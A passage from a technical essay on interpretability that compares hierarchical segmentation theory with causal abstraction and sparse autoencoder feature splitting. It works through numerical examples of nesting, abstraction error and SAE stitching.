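where the Sᵢ are the groups that R replaces. On the contour map, the boundary between 1 and 5 has a saliency of 25 and the other two have a saliency of 0.5. The wide range in between is a good reason to think that two groups describe these data well.

The tree in this example was sensible, but the theorem doesn't require that. Suppose someone had paired 0 with 6 and 1 with 5. The group {1, 5} appears at λ = 8. The group {0, 6} would only appear at 18, but the whole set becomes optimal at 9. This is the inversion fault again, and the scale-sets procedure handles it by deleting any group whose scale is larger than its parent's. The remaining levels are the four single values, then {0}, {1, 5}, {6}, then the whole set. These levels nest, but they hide the obvious structure of the data. If a method guarantees nesting over any tree, nested output is no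 evidence that the tree was a good one.

Serra and Kiran replace the requirement that costs add up, which is stronger than necessary, with two weaker conditions. First, if one way of dividing a region costs no more than another, this must remain true when the same groups from outside the region are added to both. Second, if keeping a group whole is best at one scale, it must remain best at all coarser scales. The first condition lets an algorithm build the best partition from the bottom up, one branch at a time.

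Their counterexample shows what happens without it. A segmentation's score is the total length of its boundaries, minus 5 if that total exceeds 5, and lower is better. An image has two halves, each made of two parts. A half scores 3 if divided and 2 if left whole, so the algorithm leaves both halves whole, for a total of 4. Merging them scores only 3, so the algorithm merges them and stops. But dividing both halves would have given a total boundary length of 6, and a score of 6 − 5 = 1.

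Explanations of networks can have the same problem when two attention heads can substitute for each other, because the value of including one depends on whether the other is already in the circuit. Choosing the best units separately in each part of the network may then not give the best circuit overall, and the nesting theorem no longer applies.

### Different levels in different branches

A tree contains other partitions besides its levels. In *Morphological Floodings and Optimal Cuts in Hierarchies*, Cousty and Najman define a cut as any partition whose groups all come from the tree. A horizontal cut takes all its groups from one level, while a non-horizontal cut can take large groups from one branch and small ones from another. The definition doesn't require the members of a group to be next to each other, so it also works for neurons.

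In scale-sets theory, the best cut can be any cut, not only a horizontal one. For the values 0, 1, 5 and 8, the pair {0, 1} appears at λ = 0.5, as before. The pair {5, 8} has a squared error of 4.5, so it appears at λ = 4.5. If λ is 2, the best cut is {0, 1}, {5}, {8}, which has a pair in one branch and single values in the other. The algorithm finds this cut by going down each branch from the top until it reaches a group whose scale of appearance is below λ.

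Cousty and Najman show an image hierarchy in which many tiny zones persist to very high levels. Any horizontal cut that removes them also merges large regions that the user wants to keep apart, but a non-horizontal cut can remove them without merging those regions. The equivalent for a transformer would be an explanation that treats most attention heads and MLP blocks as whole components but describes one important MLP block neuron by neuron. This is a valid partition of the model, and it gives detail only where explaining the behaviour requires it.

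Two cuts of the same tree can differ without either refining the other. In the tree for 0, 1, 5 and 6, one person might report {0, 1}, {5}, {6} and another {0}, {1}, {5, 6}. Each partition is finer in one half of the tree, but they don't contradict each other, because no group in one partly overlaps a group in the other. At λ = 0.5, both have an energy of 2, as do the partitions into four single values and into two pairs. Two careful analysts could therefore use the same data and the same λ and still report different partitions. Serra and Kiran show that tied solutions always include a finest and a coarsest one, and that a tiny extra penalty is enough to pick one of them consistently.

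### When the best levels contradict each other

The nesting theorem depends on the fixed tree. Without one, the best partition at each price can conflict with the best partition at the next. The values 0, 2, 3 and 5 are a small example, again with squared error as D and the number of groups as C:

| Groups | Best partition | D | Cheapest when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {0}, {2}, {3}, {5} | 0 | below 0.5 |
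| 3 | {0}, {2, 3}, {5} | 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 | {0, 2}, {3, 5} | 4 | 3.5 to 9 |
| 1 | {0, 2, 3, 5} | 13 | above 9 |

The best grouping puts 2 and 3 together when there are three groups, because they are the closest values, but separates them when there are two. The boundary between them disappears at λ = 0.5, returns at 3.5 and disappears again at 9. Coarsening at λ = 3.5 therefore creates a boundary, which counting groups alone would not reveal because their number still falls by one at each step.

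The two levels are incompatible, even though each is the best answer to its own question. The same can happen with separately extracted circuits or separately trained SAEs, so a disagreement between levels doesn't show that either analysis was done badly.

Someone who wants nested levels has to give something up. Keeping the best three groups leaves {0}, {2, 3, 5} or {0, 2, 3}, {5} as the best option for two groups. For {2, 3, 5} the mean is 10/3 and the squared error is 16/9 + 1/9 + 25/9, or about 4.67, so D for two groups rises from 4 to 4.67. The alternative is to keep the best two groups and accept {0, 2}, {3}, {5} as the three-group level, which raises D there from 0.5 to 2. (The two options at 4.67 are exactly tied, so the slightest change in the data would decide between them.)

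Both trees satisfy the theorem, but neither gives the lower energy at every value of λ. At λ = 1, the tree that joins 2 and 3 first reaches an energy of 3.5, and the tree that builds the two outer pairs reaches 4. At λ = 5, the energies are 14.67 and 14. For this reason, Pruvot and Brun studied how to build the tree. Guigues's procedure repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the smallest scale of appearance. Pruvot and Brun let a region merge with several neighbours at once and compared the procedures on photographs. Their methods that made one merge at a time came close to a lower bound on the energy. Versions that made many merges in parallel took less time than Guigues's procedure, even on an ordinary sequential computer.

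### How much nesting can cost

In the example, the better of the two trees has a D of 4.67 where 4 was possible, a ratio of about 1.17. Arutyunova and Röglin (2022) ask in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* how large this ratio can get. For a given tree, they compare the objective value at each number of groups with the lowest possible value for that number, and take the largest ratio. The price of hierarchy is the smallest number α such that every data set has some tree whose largest ratio is at most α. This definition ignores computing time, so even an unlimited search could not guarantee a smaller ratio for every data set.

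They found exact prices for three measures of cost, all based on the worst group in the partition:

- If the cost is the distance from a group's centre to its farthest member, and the centre has to be a member of the group, the price is exactly 4.
- If the centre can be anywhere in the space, the price is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.
- If the cost is the distance between the two farthest members of a group, the price is again 3 + 2√2.

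These are worst cases, and the data sets that come close to them are elaborate constructions. But they show that nesting can affect the quality of the results as well as their presentation. On some data, every nested set of levels has at least one level that is several times worse than the best partition at that level.

Less is known about costs that add up over all the elements. For k-median, where the cost is the sum of distances from each element to its group's centre, the known upper bound is 16, and until recently there was no lower bound above 1. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to the golden ratio, about 1.618. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues had a language model write and improve programs that generate difficult data sets. The best program forced a ratio of 1.538, and they simplified and generalised it by hand to get the final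 bound.

Requiring partitions to nest sometimes makes none of them worse. Draganov, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *I Want 'Em All (At Once)*, proved that when distances satisfy the ultrametric inequality, a best partition can be chosen for each number of groups so that all the partitions nest. This holds for k-median, k-means (which uses squared distances) and k-center (which uses the largest distance). The condition isn't necessary, since the best partitions of the points 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line also nest, even though the distances between them aren't ultrametric.

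Most data don't have ultrametric distances, so an analyst has to fit some first. The resulting partitions are best for the fitted distances, which may differ considerably from the original ones. Draganov and colleagues cite a known result that, for general data, the best guarantee on this distortion grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The loss from requiring nested partitions remains, but it occurs in the fitting step, where it is easier to overlook.

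### Measuring how far two partitions are from nesting

Real partitions seldom nest perfectly, so it helps to measure how far they are from nesting. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, needed such a measure to compare how different people divide up a photograph. One person may outline a dog, and another may outline its head, body and legs separately. The measure shouldn't count this as an error, because the two people agree about the scene and differ only in detail.

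Let S(p) be the group that contains element p in partition S, and T(p) the group that contains it in partition T. The local refinement error is the share of S(p) that lies outside T(p):

e(S, T, p) = |S(p) \ T(p)| / |S(p)|

It is zero when S(p) lies inside T(p). The reverse error, e(T, S, p), is zero when T(p) lies inside S(p). Martin and colleagues combine the two over all n elements in two ways:

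global error = (1/n) × min{Σ e(S, T, p), Σ e(T, S, p)}

local error = (1/n) × Σ min{e(S, T, p), e(T, S, p)}

The global error requires one partition to be finer everywhere. The local error lets each partition be finer in different places, so it is never larger than the global error. If one partition refines the other, both errors are 0.

For the values 0, 2, 3 and 5, the best three groups, S, are {0}, {2, 3} and {5}, and the best two, T, are {0, 2} and {3, 5}. From S to T, the values 0 and 5 have no error because their groups in S lie inside their groups in T. The values 2 and 3 each have an error of ½ because half of {2, 3} lies outside the group that contains them in T. These errors sum to 1. From T to S, all four values have an error of ½, and the sum is 2. The global error is the smaller sum divided by the number of values, which is 1/4. The local error is also 1/4.

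The cut {0, 1}, {5}, {6} doesn't contradict the cut {0}, {1}, {5, 6} of the same tree. The sum is 1 in each direction, so the global error is again 0.25, but the local error is 0. Reporting both errors can distinguish a real conflict from a difference in where people chose to add detail, which the global error alone can't do.

People were fairly consistent by these measures. The first version of the database had 150 segmentations of 50 images by 10 people. Their instructions were deliberately vague, asking them to divide each image into pieces of roughly equal importance and suggesting 2 to 20 pieces as a reasonable number. Two people's segmentations of the same image had an average global error of 0.11 and an average local error of 0.07, even though the number of pieces could vary by a factor of 10. For segmentations of different images, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.4. The Normalized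 Cuts algorithm, set to produce the same numbers of pieces as the human segmentations, had an average global error of 0.28 and an average local error of 0.22 when compared with people's segmentations of the same image.

Martin and colleagues point out a serious weakness in both of their measures. If S puts every element in its own group, then S(p) is just {p}, which lies inside any T(p), so the error is 0 for every T. If T is a single group, nothing lies outside it, so the error is 0 for every S. In their data, some segmentations of one image were so crude that all the others refined them, which produced a spike of zero errors between unrelated images. They therefore advise using the measures only when both partitions have about the same number of groups.

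That advice is hard to follow when comparing coarse and fine explanations, because their sizes differ by design. If the elements are MLP neurons and the fine partition treats each neuron as its own unit, the error against any grouping into blocks is exactly 0, even for a random grouping. The error is informative only when the fine units are groups of several elements, and even then it needs to be compared with chance. For example, 0, 2, 3 and 5 can be split into two pairs in three ways. Against the three groups {0}, {2, 3}, {5}, one of these splits has a global error of 0 and the other two have 0.25, for an average of about 0.17. The best two-group partition has an error of 0.25, so it fits the best three-group partition worse than a random pairing would on average.

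## What does agreement under intervention require?

Nesting, non-creation and stable boundaries all concern which units belong together. Two divisions of a network can satisfy all three while the explanations built on them predict different outputs when someone ablates an attention head. The theory of causal abstraction addresses the fourth condition, agreement under intervention, by defining when a coarse causal model and a fine one describe the same system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

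### A fine model, a coarse model and a map

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network has this form, since its activations are the variables and its weights determine the rules. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Ablation and patching are interventions in this sense.

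Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small network that compares shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. This algorithm is the coarse model. The fine model is a network with two input neurons for each shape and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. They chose its weights by hand so that it would follow the algorithm. Relating the two models takes four steps:

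1. Assign each neuron to one variable of the algorithm or to none. Here, four neurons in the first hidden layer go to "first pair matches" and the other four to "second pair matches". The later hidden neurons go to nothing.
2. For each variable of the algorithm, decide which activation patterns stand for which value.
3. Match the interventions. Setting the first four neurons to a pattern that stands for "true" corresponds to setting "first pair matches" to true.
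4. Check that the two models agree after every matched intervention.

The check in the last step is an equation. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(fine model under i) = coarse model under ω(i)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes if both routes give the same result.

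Suppose the input is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. The researcher runs the network on (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle), saves the four activations for the first pair, and pastes them into the original run. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to true, and the network's output does. Geiger and colleagues confirmed the equation for every swap of this kind, including all 531,441 ways of combining one original input with two others, one for each pair.

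Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm. If someone sets the four neurons to a pattern that no input produces, the pattern represents neither true nor false, so the equation does not apply.

Any map of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Segmentation theory has a counterpart only for merging variables. A circuit drops all the variables outside it.

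Because the first step partitions the neurons, no neuron can belong to two coarse variables. Features that are directions in activation space don't meet this requirement, since one neuron may contribute to many of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a researcher to first redescribe the activations without losing information, then partition the new variables. A rotation can do this by giving each feature its own axis, as long as the features are perpendicular. SAE latents lose some information because they only approximate the activations, so the exact theory does not apply to them directly.

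### Exact and approximate agreement

A single exception is enough to break exact agreement. Approximate agreement needs a measure of how far the models are from agreeing. Geiger and colleagues show that this measure depends on how to calculate the distance between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to summarise the distances. The choice of summary alone can determine whether the models count as approximately agreeing. For example, if an explanation is completely wrong on 1% of interventions and right on the rest, its average error is 0.01 and its worst-case error is 1.

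The version researchers developed for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention patches in activations from another input, as in the shapes example. The researcher makes the matching swap in the coarse model and compares its output with the network's. The accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

A small case shows what this adds to comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. Let a network copy one input bit into two units, a and b, and switch its output on if either unit is on. Someone proposes that the output depends on a alone. This is right on every input, because a and b are always equal. Now swap in the value of a from another run:

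| Original input | Source of a | Network's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction fails in the third row, where b keeps the output on. If the four cases are equally common, interchange intervention accuracy is 0.75, even though accuracy on ordinary inputs is 1. An explanation that treats a and b as a single unit would score 1 on both measures.

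The measure compares only outputs, so it can miss a mistake about an intermediate variable. It also uses only activations that some input produces, which keeps the network in states it actually reaches but leaves its behaviour in other states untested.

### Apparent contradictions between levels

Two explanations can look contradictory because their authors intervened on different things. Suppose an attention head carries two features on some input, one of which adds 3 to the output score while the other subtracts 3. In a second network, the output is 1 if unit a or unit b is on, and both are on. Ablation gives these results:

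| What the researcher ablates | Output with opposing features | Output with a OR b |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 1 |
| the first part only | 7 | 1 |
| the second part only | 13 | 1 |
| both parts together | 10 | 0 |

When a head contains two opposing features, ablating the whole head leaves this output unchanged at 10, while ablating either feature alone moves it by 3. Both results are correct, but the first doesn't show that the head contains nothing the network uses, and the second doesn't show that the head as a whole matters.

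In causal abstraction terms, a coarse model in which the head is either intact or ablated has no state for "one feature removed", so ablating a single feature can't contradict it. A richer coarse model could represent the head by its net contribution, which is −3, 0 or 3. Removing the positive feature would then correspond to setting the net contribution to −3, and both levels would predict 7.

The result of intervening on the head also depends on the input. Ablating the head will change the output on another input where only one of the features is active. If the two features always appear together at equal strength, swapping in the whole head's activation from another run will never reveal them.

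With a OR b, the positions are reversed, and only the researcher who ablates both units together sees an effect. The same is true of backup heads. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time can conclude that each is unnecessary while the other is on, but can't conclude that the two units play no part.

The two cases differ in whether a researcher could have predicted the joint effect from single ablations. The opposing features have effects of −3 and +3, which sum to 0, the effect of ablating both. Someone who knew that the contributions added up could have predicted this head-level result from the feature-level ones. For a OR b, the single effects are both 0, but the joint effect is −1. A researcher couldn't have predicted that from the single ablations, so they have to ablate the pair.

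Both cases also show that circuits can violate the structural conditions even when the explanations agree about every intervention. Suppose each researcher includes only the units whose ablation changes the output. In the opposing-features case, the feature-level circuit contains two features from a head that the head-level circuit leaves out, which violates nesting. In the a OR b case, the coarse circuit contains the pair and the fine circuit contains neither unit, which violates non-creation. A failure of nesting or non-creation is therefore a reason to check which ablations each researcher used before concluding that either circuit is wrong.

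Two explanations of a network can contradict each other only about an intervention that both can represent. If both are exact abstractions of the network, they can't disagree about any output they share after such an intervention, because each has to match the network. If they are only approximate, they can disagree by at most the sum of their errors, as long as both errors cover that intervention and use the same distance metric. When two researchers find a larger disagreement, either one of them has made a mistake or they haven't run the same test.

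### Chains of levels

A researcher might relate neurons to components, then components to an algorithm, and want to conclude that the algorithm describes the neurons. For exact abstraction, the conclusion follows. Call the three models N, K and A, let τ₁ and ω₁ relate N to K, and let τ₂ and ω₂ relate K to A. For any intervention i that the maps cover,

τ₂(τ₁(N under i)) = τ₂(K under ω₁(i)) = A under ω₂(ω₁(i))

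The first equality holds because K is exact for N, and the second because A is exact for K. Two exact coarsening steps therefore combine into one exact coarsening, much as two smoothing steps combine into one under the semigroup rule.

Approximate abstraction doesn't guarantee this. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature T of a room. Each air conditioner has settings from 1 to 100, and T also runs from 1 to 100. In the detailed model, the probability that T = n is proportional to

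- 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is set to 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first has any other setting.

The first simplification of this model removes the second air conditioner's influence on the temperature, and the next also removes the influence of the first air conditioner. Each step keeps the remaining probabilities as close as possible to the original ones.

To compare predictions, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

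KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

When someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the detailed model and the final one is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two steps, 0.61.

The probability that T is above 1 falls from 39% in the detailed model to about 17% after the first simplification and about 1.2% after the second. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% for the last figure, but their own formulas give 1.2%.) The final model therefore greatly underestimates how likely high temperatures are. KL divergence averages over the reference distribution. In the second step the reference is the middle model, which rarely predicts high temperatures itself, so this error adds little to the divergence. The same error adds much more when the reference is the detailed model, where high temperatures are common.

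Limiting the KL divergence of each step, however strictly, does not limit the divergence of the two steps combined. Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any ε > 0 and any K, there are three distributions for which both steps have a divergence below ε and the combined step has a divergence above K. This matters for work on neural networks because Geiger and colleagues list KL divergence among the measures for scoring explanations.

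Rischel and Weichwald define error differently, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin flip decides which of two models a result is drawn from, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the result gives about the flip. Its square root is a true distance, and the error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all the interventions in the coarse model. For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, which sum to 0.42, and the combined step has an error of 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined error never exceeds the sum.

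The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. It also requires that translating two results to a coarser level never moves them further apart, and this can fail even for sensible distances. Suppose a component-level explanation predicts a score of 0.1 where the network has −0.1, an error of only 0.2. If the next level keeps only the sign of the score, the prediction becomes completely wrong. A researcher who measures error in scores at one level and in answers at the next therefore can't just add the two errors.

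Errors don't have to grow along a chain of abstractions. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that if the middle model gets a mechanism wrong and the coarsest model gets it right again, the combined error is zero. So an algorithm may describe a network better than the component-level explanation it came from.

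A coarse model with a single variable that has a single value is an extreme case. It agrees perfectly with any fine model under the usual measure of consistency, because it predicts nothing that could be wrong. Information loss is a second measure that addresses this problem by translating the coarse result back to the fine level and comparing it with the fine model's result. It is always at least as large as the inconsistency, and a model chosen to minimise one may do badly on the other.

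### Checking an explanation piece by piece

Errors add up across levels if the measure is right, but not across the parts of one explanation. Zennaro and colleagues prove the second point with a fine model in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly. The coarse model has only the chain from X to Y to Z.

For example, let X be a fair coin flip, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 only if X and Y are both 1. In the coarse model, Y still copies X, but Z is 1 with probability ½ when Y is 1, and 0 when Y is 0.

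- Setting X gives the same value of Y in both models, so the link from X to Y passes.
- Setting Y to 1 makes Z equal to 1 half the time in both models, because in the fine model X is still a coin flip. Setting Y to 0 makes Z equal to 0 in both. The link from Y to Z passes too.
- Setting X to 1 makes Z equal to 1 every time in the fine model, but only half the time in the coarse one.

In this example, each link is exact, but the chain as a whole is wrong because it omits the direct edge from X to Z. Someone who confirms every edge of a circuit separately may therefore still have the wrong circuit. Testing the whole path would reveal the missing edge.

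As a second counterexample, a coarse model can be exact when someone sets either of two variables alone but wrong when they set both. The same happens in the a OR b case, where a model that always outputs 1 correctly predicts the result of each single ablation but not of the joint one.

As a result, testing the parts cannot in general replace testing the whole. Zennaro and colleagues' complete test compares the two models for every choice of variables to set and other variables to observe. With 10 coarse variables, there are 57,002 combinations, before counting the values each variable can take. They suggest testing a smaller set of combinations that fits the purpose of the explanation. In one of their simulations, sets aimed at the intervention of interest led to better predictions than a broader set, because the broader set forced a compromise among many interventions.

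### Which measures find a wrong explanation?

A measure can have good mathematical properties and still miss the mistakes that people make. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested measures for this problem on ten systems whose right coarse explanation is known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles explained by the ideal gas law, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, several electronic circuits and the MOS 6502 processor. Another is a small transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so the algorithm it runs is known exactly. For each system, the researchers built wrong explanations or altered the system so that the right one no longer held.

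They ran more than thirty measures on these pairs. Some measures compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and others compare how strongly outputs respond to changes in the inputs. A third group measures the information in internal states, for example by training a classifier to read a variable from them, and a fourth uses interventions. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid explanations from invalid ones, and the first three groups did not do so reliably.

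Six further tests each contained one planted fault that was invisible in ordinary operation or appeared only under particular interventions. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so the output is right and the intermediate value is wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy missed this fault, as its definition implies: swapping m between runs changes the final output by the same amount in both models. (Whether it is a fault depends on fixing the value map in advance. If the map could be chosen afterwards, 3x would just be another name for 2x.)

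Interchange intervention accuracy caught two of the six faults. One of these detections is surprising, because the fault appears only at an intermediate value that no input produces, and a swap between real runs should never reach that value. The metric also missed a case where the explanation left out a real effect of m on the output, which a swap should reveal. The implementation seems to differ from Geiger and colleagues' definition, so the count of two is less informative than the wrong intermediate value.

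The Causal Abstraction Error, a new measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, detected all six faults. It is the average distance, over a sample of interventions, between the coarse model's prediction and the translated result from the fine model. The comparison can include intermediate variables. The measure also intervenes on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. When they removed these extra interventions, the measure missed two faults.

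One of those two explains why unmapped parts need testing. The explanation has x determining m, and m determining the output. In the faulty system, the output is actually

y = m OR (a XOR b)

where a and b are unmapped and "XOR" means that exactly one of them is on. Both are normally 0, so y equals m and the explanation looks perfect. Ablating them to 0 changes nothing because they are 0 already, and setting both to 1 changes nothing either. Only someone who changes them independently finds that they can switch the output on. A standard faithfulness score would also miss this if a and b were 0 on every prompt, since patching would replace 0 with 0.

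Someone who only wants to explain behaviour on familiar inputs can reasonably say that a path none of those inputs activates isn't part of how the system works. But editing the network or running it on unfamiliar inputs might activate the path, and anyone relying on an explanation that treats a and b as irrelevant would have no warning.

Testing unmapped parts also has a drawback. In one of the six tests, the random changes sometimes pushed the system into unusual states where even the valid explanation scored badly, which made the invalid one harder to pick out. The problem would probably be worse in a language model, where noise in hundreds of unmapped heads could disrupt almost any behaviour and make a bad score weak evidence against the explanation.

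There are other reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. Méloux and colleagues designed both the six faults and the measure that caught them all. At most two of the ten main systems have any unmapped parts (the paper's appendices disagree about one of them), so the evidence for testing such parts comes mostly from the planted faults. The only neural network is tiny and was built to follow its algorithm. Trained networks are less tidy, and nobody knows their correct explanations in advance.

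For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation, but rare errors took more. In transformers compiled for increasingly long sequences, the number needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the error and didn't otherwise depend on the size of the network. If an explanation fails on one intervention in a thousand, 30 random samples will usually include no failures, and a researcher needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

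### When the errors add up

Méloux and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, the error from neurons to algorithm is at most the error from neurons to components plus the error from components to algorithm. The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It also assumes that the interventions at the three levels are compatible. Roughly, if a researcher translates the interventions tested on the neurons into interventions on components, the result must be the same mix of interventions used to compare the components with the algorithm.

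The same assumption lets us combine interchange intervention accuracies along a chain of explanations. Suppose the component-level explanation matches the network on 95% of swaps, and the algorithm matches the component-level explanation on 90% of the translated swaps. Then at most 5% + 10% = 15% of swaps fail either comparison, so the algorithm matches the network on at least 85%.

The two scores guarantee nothing unless the interventions are compatible. If the first comparison patches in activations from other prompts and the second sets components to zero, the algorithm could be wrong about every patch from another prompt even though both scores look good. Méloux and colleagues give a sufficient condition, that all interventions are equally likely and every coarse value corresponds to the same number of fine states, but there is no reason to expect a trained network to meet it. A researcher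 can avoid the problem by choosing the interventions at the finest level and translating them upwards for every later comparison.

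## Do features found at different dictionary sizes nest?

Researchers first described feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of several sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. The base64 example comes from this work. A dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, a dictionary of 4,096 had three that together seemed to cover the same text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. A comment under the forum post *stitching saes of different sizes* gives a similar case, in which a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152.

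These examples suggest that latents form a tree, splitting as the dictionary grows and merging again as it shrinks. Dictionary size would then work like the scale parameter λ. But the researchers had already noticed in 2023 that latents could also merge as the dictionary grew.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define what a perfect split would look like. The parent latent has direction d and activation z. Each child has the same direction and is active on its own share of the parent's inputs, at the parent's strength. With three children,

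z d = z₁ d + z₂ d + z₃ d

on every input, because only one child is active at a time. Ablating the three children together then has exactly the same effect as ablating the parent, so a perfect split satisfies both nesting and interventional agreement. Real dictionaries also contain latents with no parent and latents with more than one.

### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what the extra latents in a larger dictionary do. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller SAE's error rose or fell. Suppose an activation vector extends 10 units along some direction. If the small SAE misses this direction, its squared error there is 100, and a new latent that contributes 9 units reduces it to 1. If the small SAE already contributes 9, the same latent brings the total to 18 and raises the error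 from 1 to 64.

Leask and colleagues call a latent from the large SAE novel if it adds information the small SAE lacks. Reconstruction latents repeat what the small SAE already represents, so they belong in it only as replacements. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by direction, counting a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the small SAE was below 0.7. They chose this threshold for GPT-2 because adding latents below it tended to reduce the error, while adding latents above it tended to increase it. The same reasoning gave 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They then built a bipartite graph linking each small-SAE latent to every large-SAE latent whose similarity to it was above the threshold. Within each connected group, they replaced all the small SAE's latents with the large SAE's at once.

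They applied this to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and to two Gemma dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novelty, because 94% of latents had a match between two SAEs of the same size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same work as finding that about a third of latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size.

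One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent is active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

The remaining 879 latents are reconstruction latents. Since the smaller dictionary has only 768 latents, at least one must be linked to two or more in the larger dictionary, as splitting predicts. Swapping in these groups completes the change from the small SAE to the large one and reduces the error by 18% in total. Swaps also nearly always reduce the number of latents active at once.

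Novel latents are compatible with non-creation, which lets a coarse description leave things out. They violate a strict reading of nesting, because "make sure" belongs to no coarse unit. Adding a leftover group for everything the small SAE misses would formally restore nesting, but it wouldn't help someone who uses the small dictionary as a summary of the large one. The summary would include base64 without its subtypes, but it would omit "make sure" altogether.

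### Latents with two parents

Some reconstruction latents are linked to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues give examples but not a count, so it is unclear how common this is. Adding a leftover group would not make these latents nest, because each is linked to more than one coarse latent.

Their example of coloured shapes shows how nesting can fail. The small dictionary has six latents for individual colours and shapes, and the large one has nine for their combinations. Let b and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", and suppose the network represents a blue square as b + s. The small dictionary reconstructs this exactly with two latents, each at strength 1. The large dictionary's "blue square" latent has the direction (b + s)/√2 and reconstructs the same vector exactly at strength √2. Total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41, so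 a penalty on activation favours the large dictionary even though both have zero error.

The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with both "blue" and "square", just above the 0.7 threshold for a link. "Blue square" connects "blue" to "square", "red square" connects "square" to "red", and so on until all 15 latents are in one group. Stitching can therefore only replace all six latents in the small dictionary with all nine in the large one.

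The threshold also misses some latents of this kind. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the small dictionary contained all three. Some of the 657 novel latents may be combinations like this, although the group as a whole adds information, since it lowers the error.

The nine combinations nest inside the three colours, and also inside the three shapes. They don't nest inside the small dictionary as a whole because it contains both sets, so every input belongs to one colour latent and one shape latent. A lattice can represent this because a unit in it can have several parents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it is active, and arrange these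 sets and their overlaps in a lattice.

The lattice provides a test of whether a dictionary can already pick out a given set of inputs. Find every latent that is active on all of the inputs, then find every input on which all those latents are active. If the result is the original set, the dictionary can already pick it out. In the small dictionary, the latents active on all blue squares are "blue" and "square", and only blue squares activate both, so "blue square" adds no new distinction. Digits in base64 share only the general base64 latent, which is active on all base64 text, so "digits in base64" does add a distinction (unless some other latent happens to separate digits from letters). Zhang and colleagues define the lattice for a single SAE, but a researcher could use this test to check one dictionary's latents against another's.

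The two dictionaries give different results for ablation but the same result for patching in a different colour. Ablating "blue" in the small dictionary turns b + s into s, a square with no colour. Ablating "blue square" in the large one leaves nothing, and ablating any set of its whole latents cannot remove only the colour. However, replacing "blue" with "red" in the small dictionary has the same effect as replacing "blue square" with "red square" in the large one.

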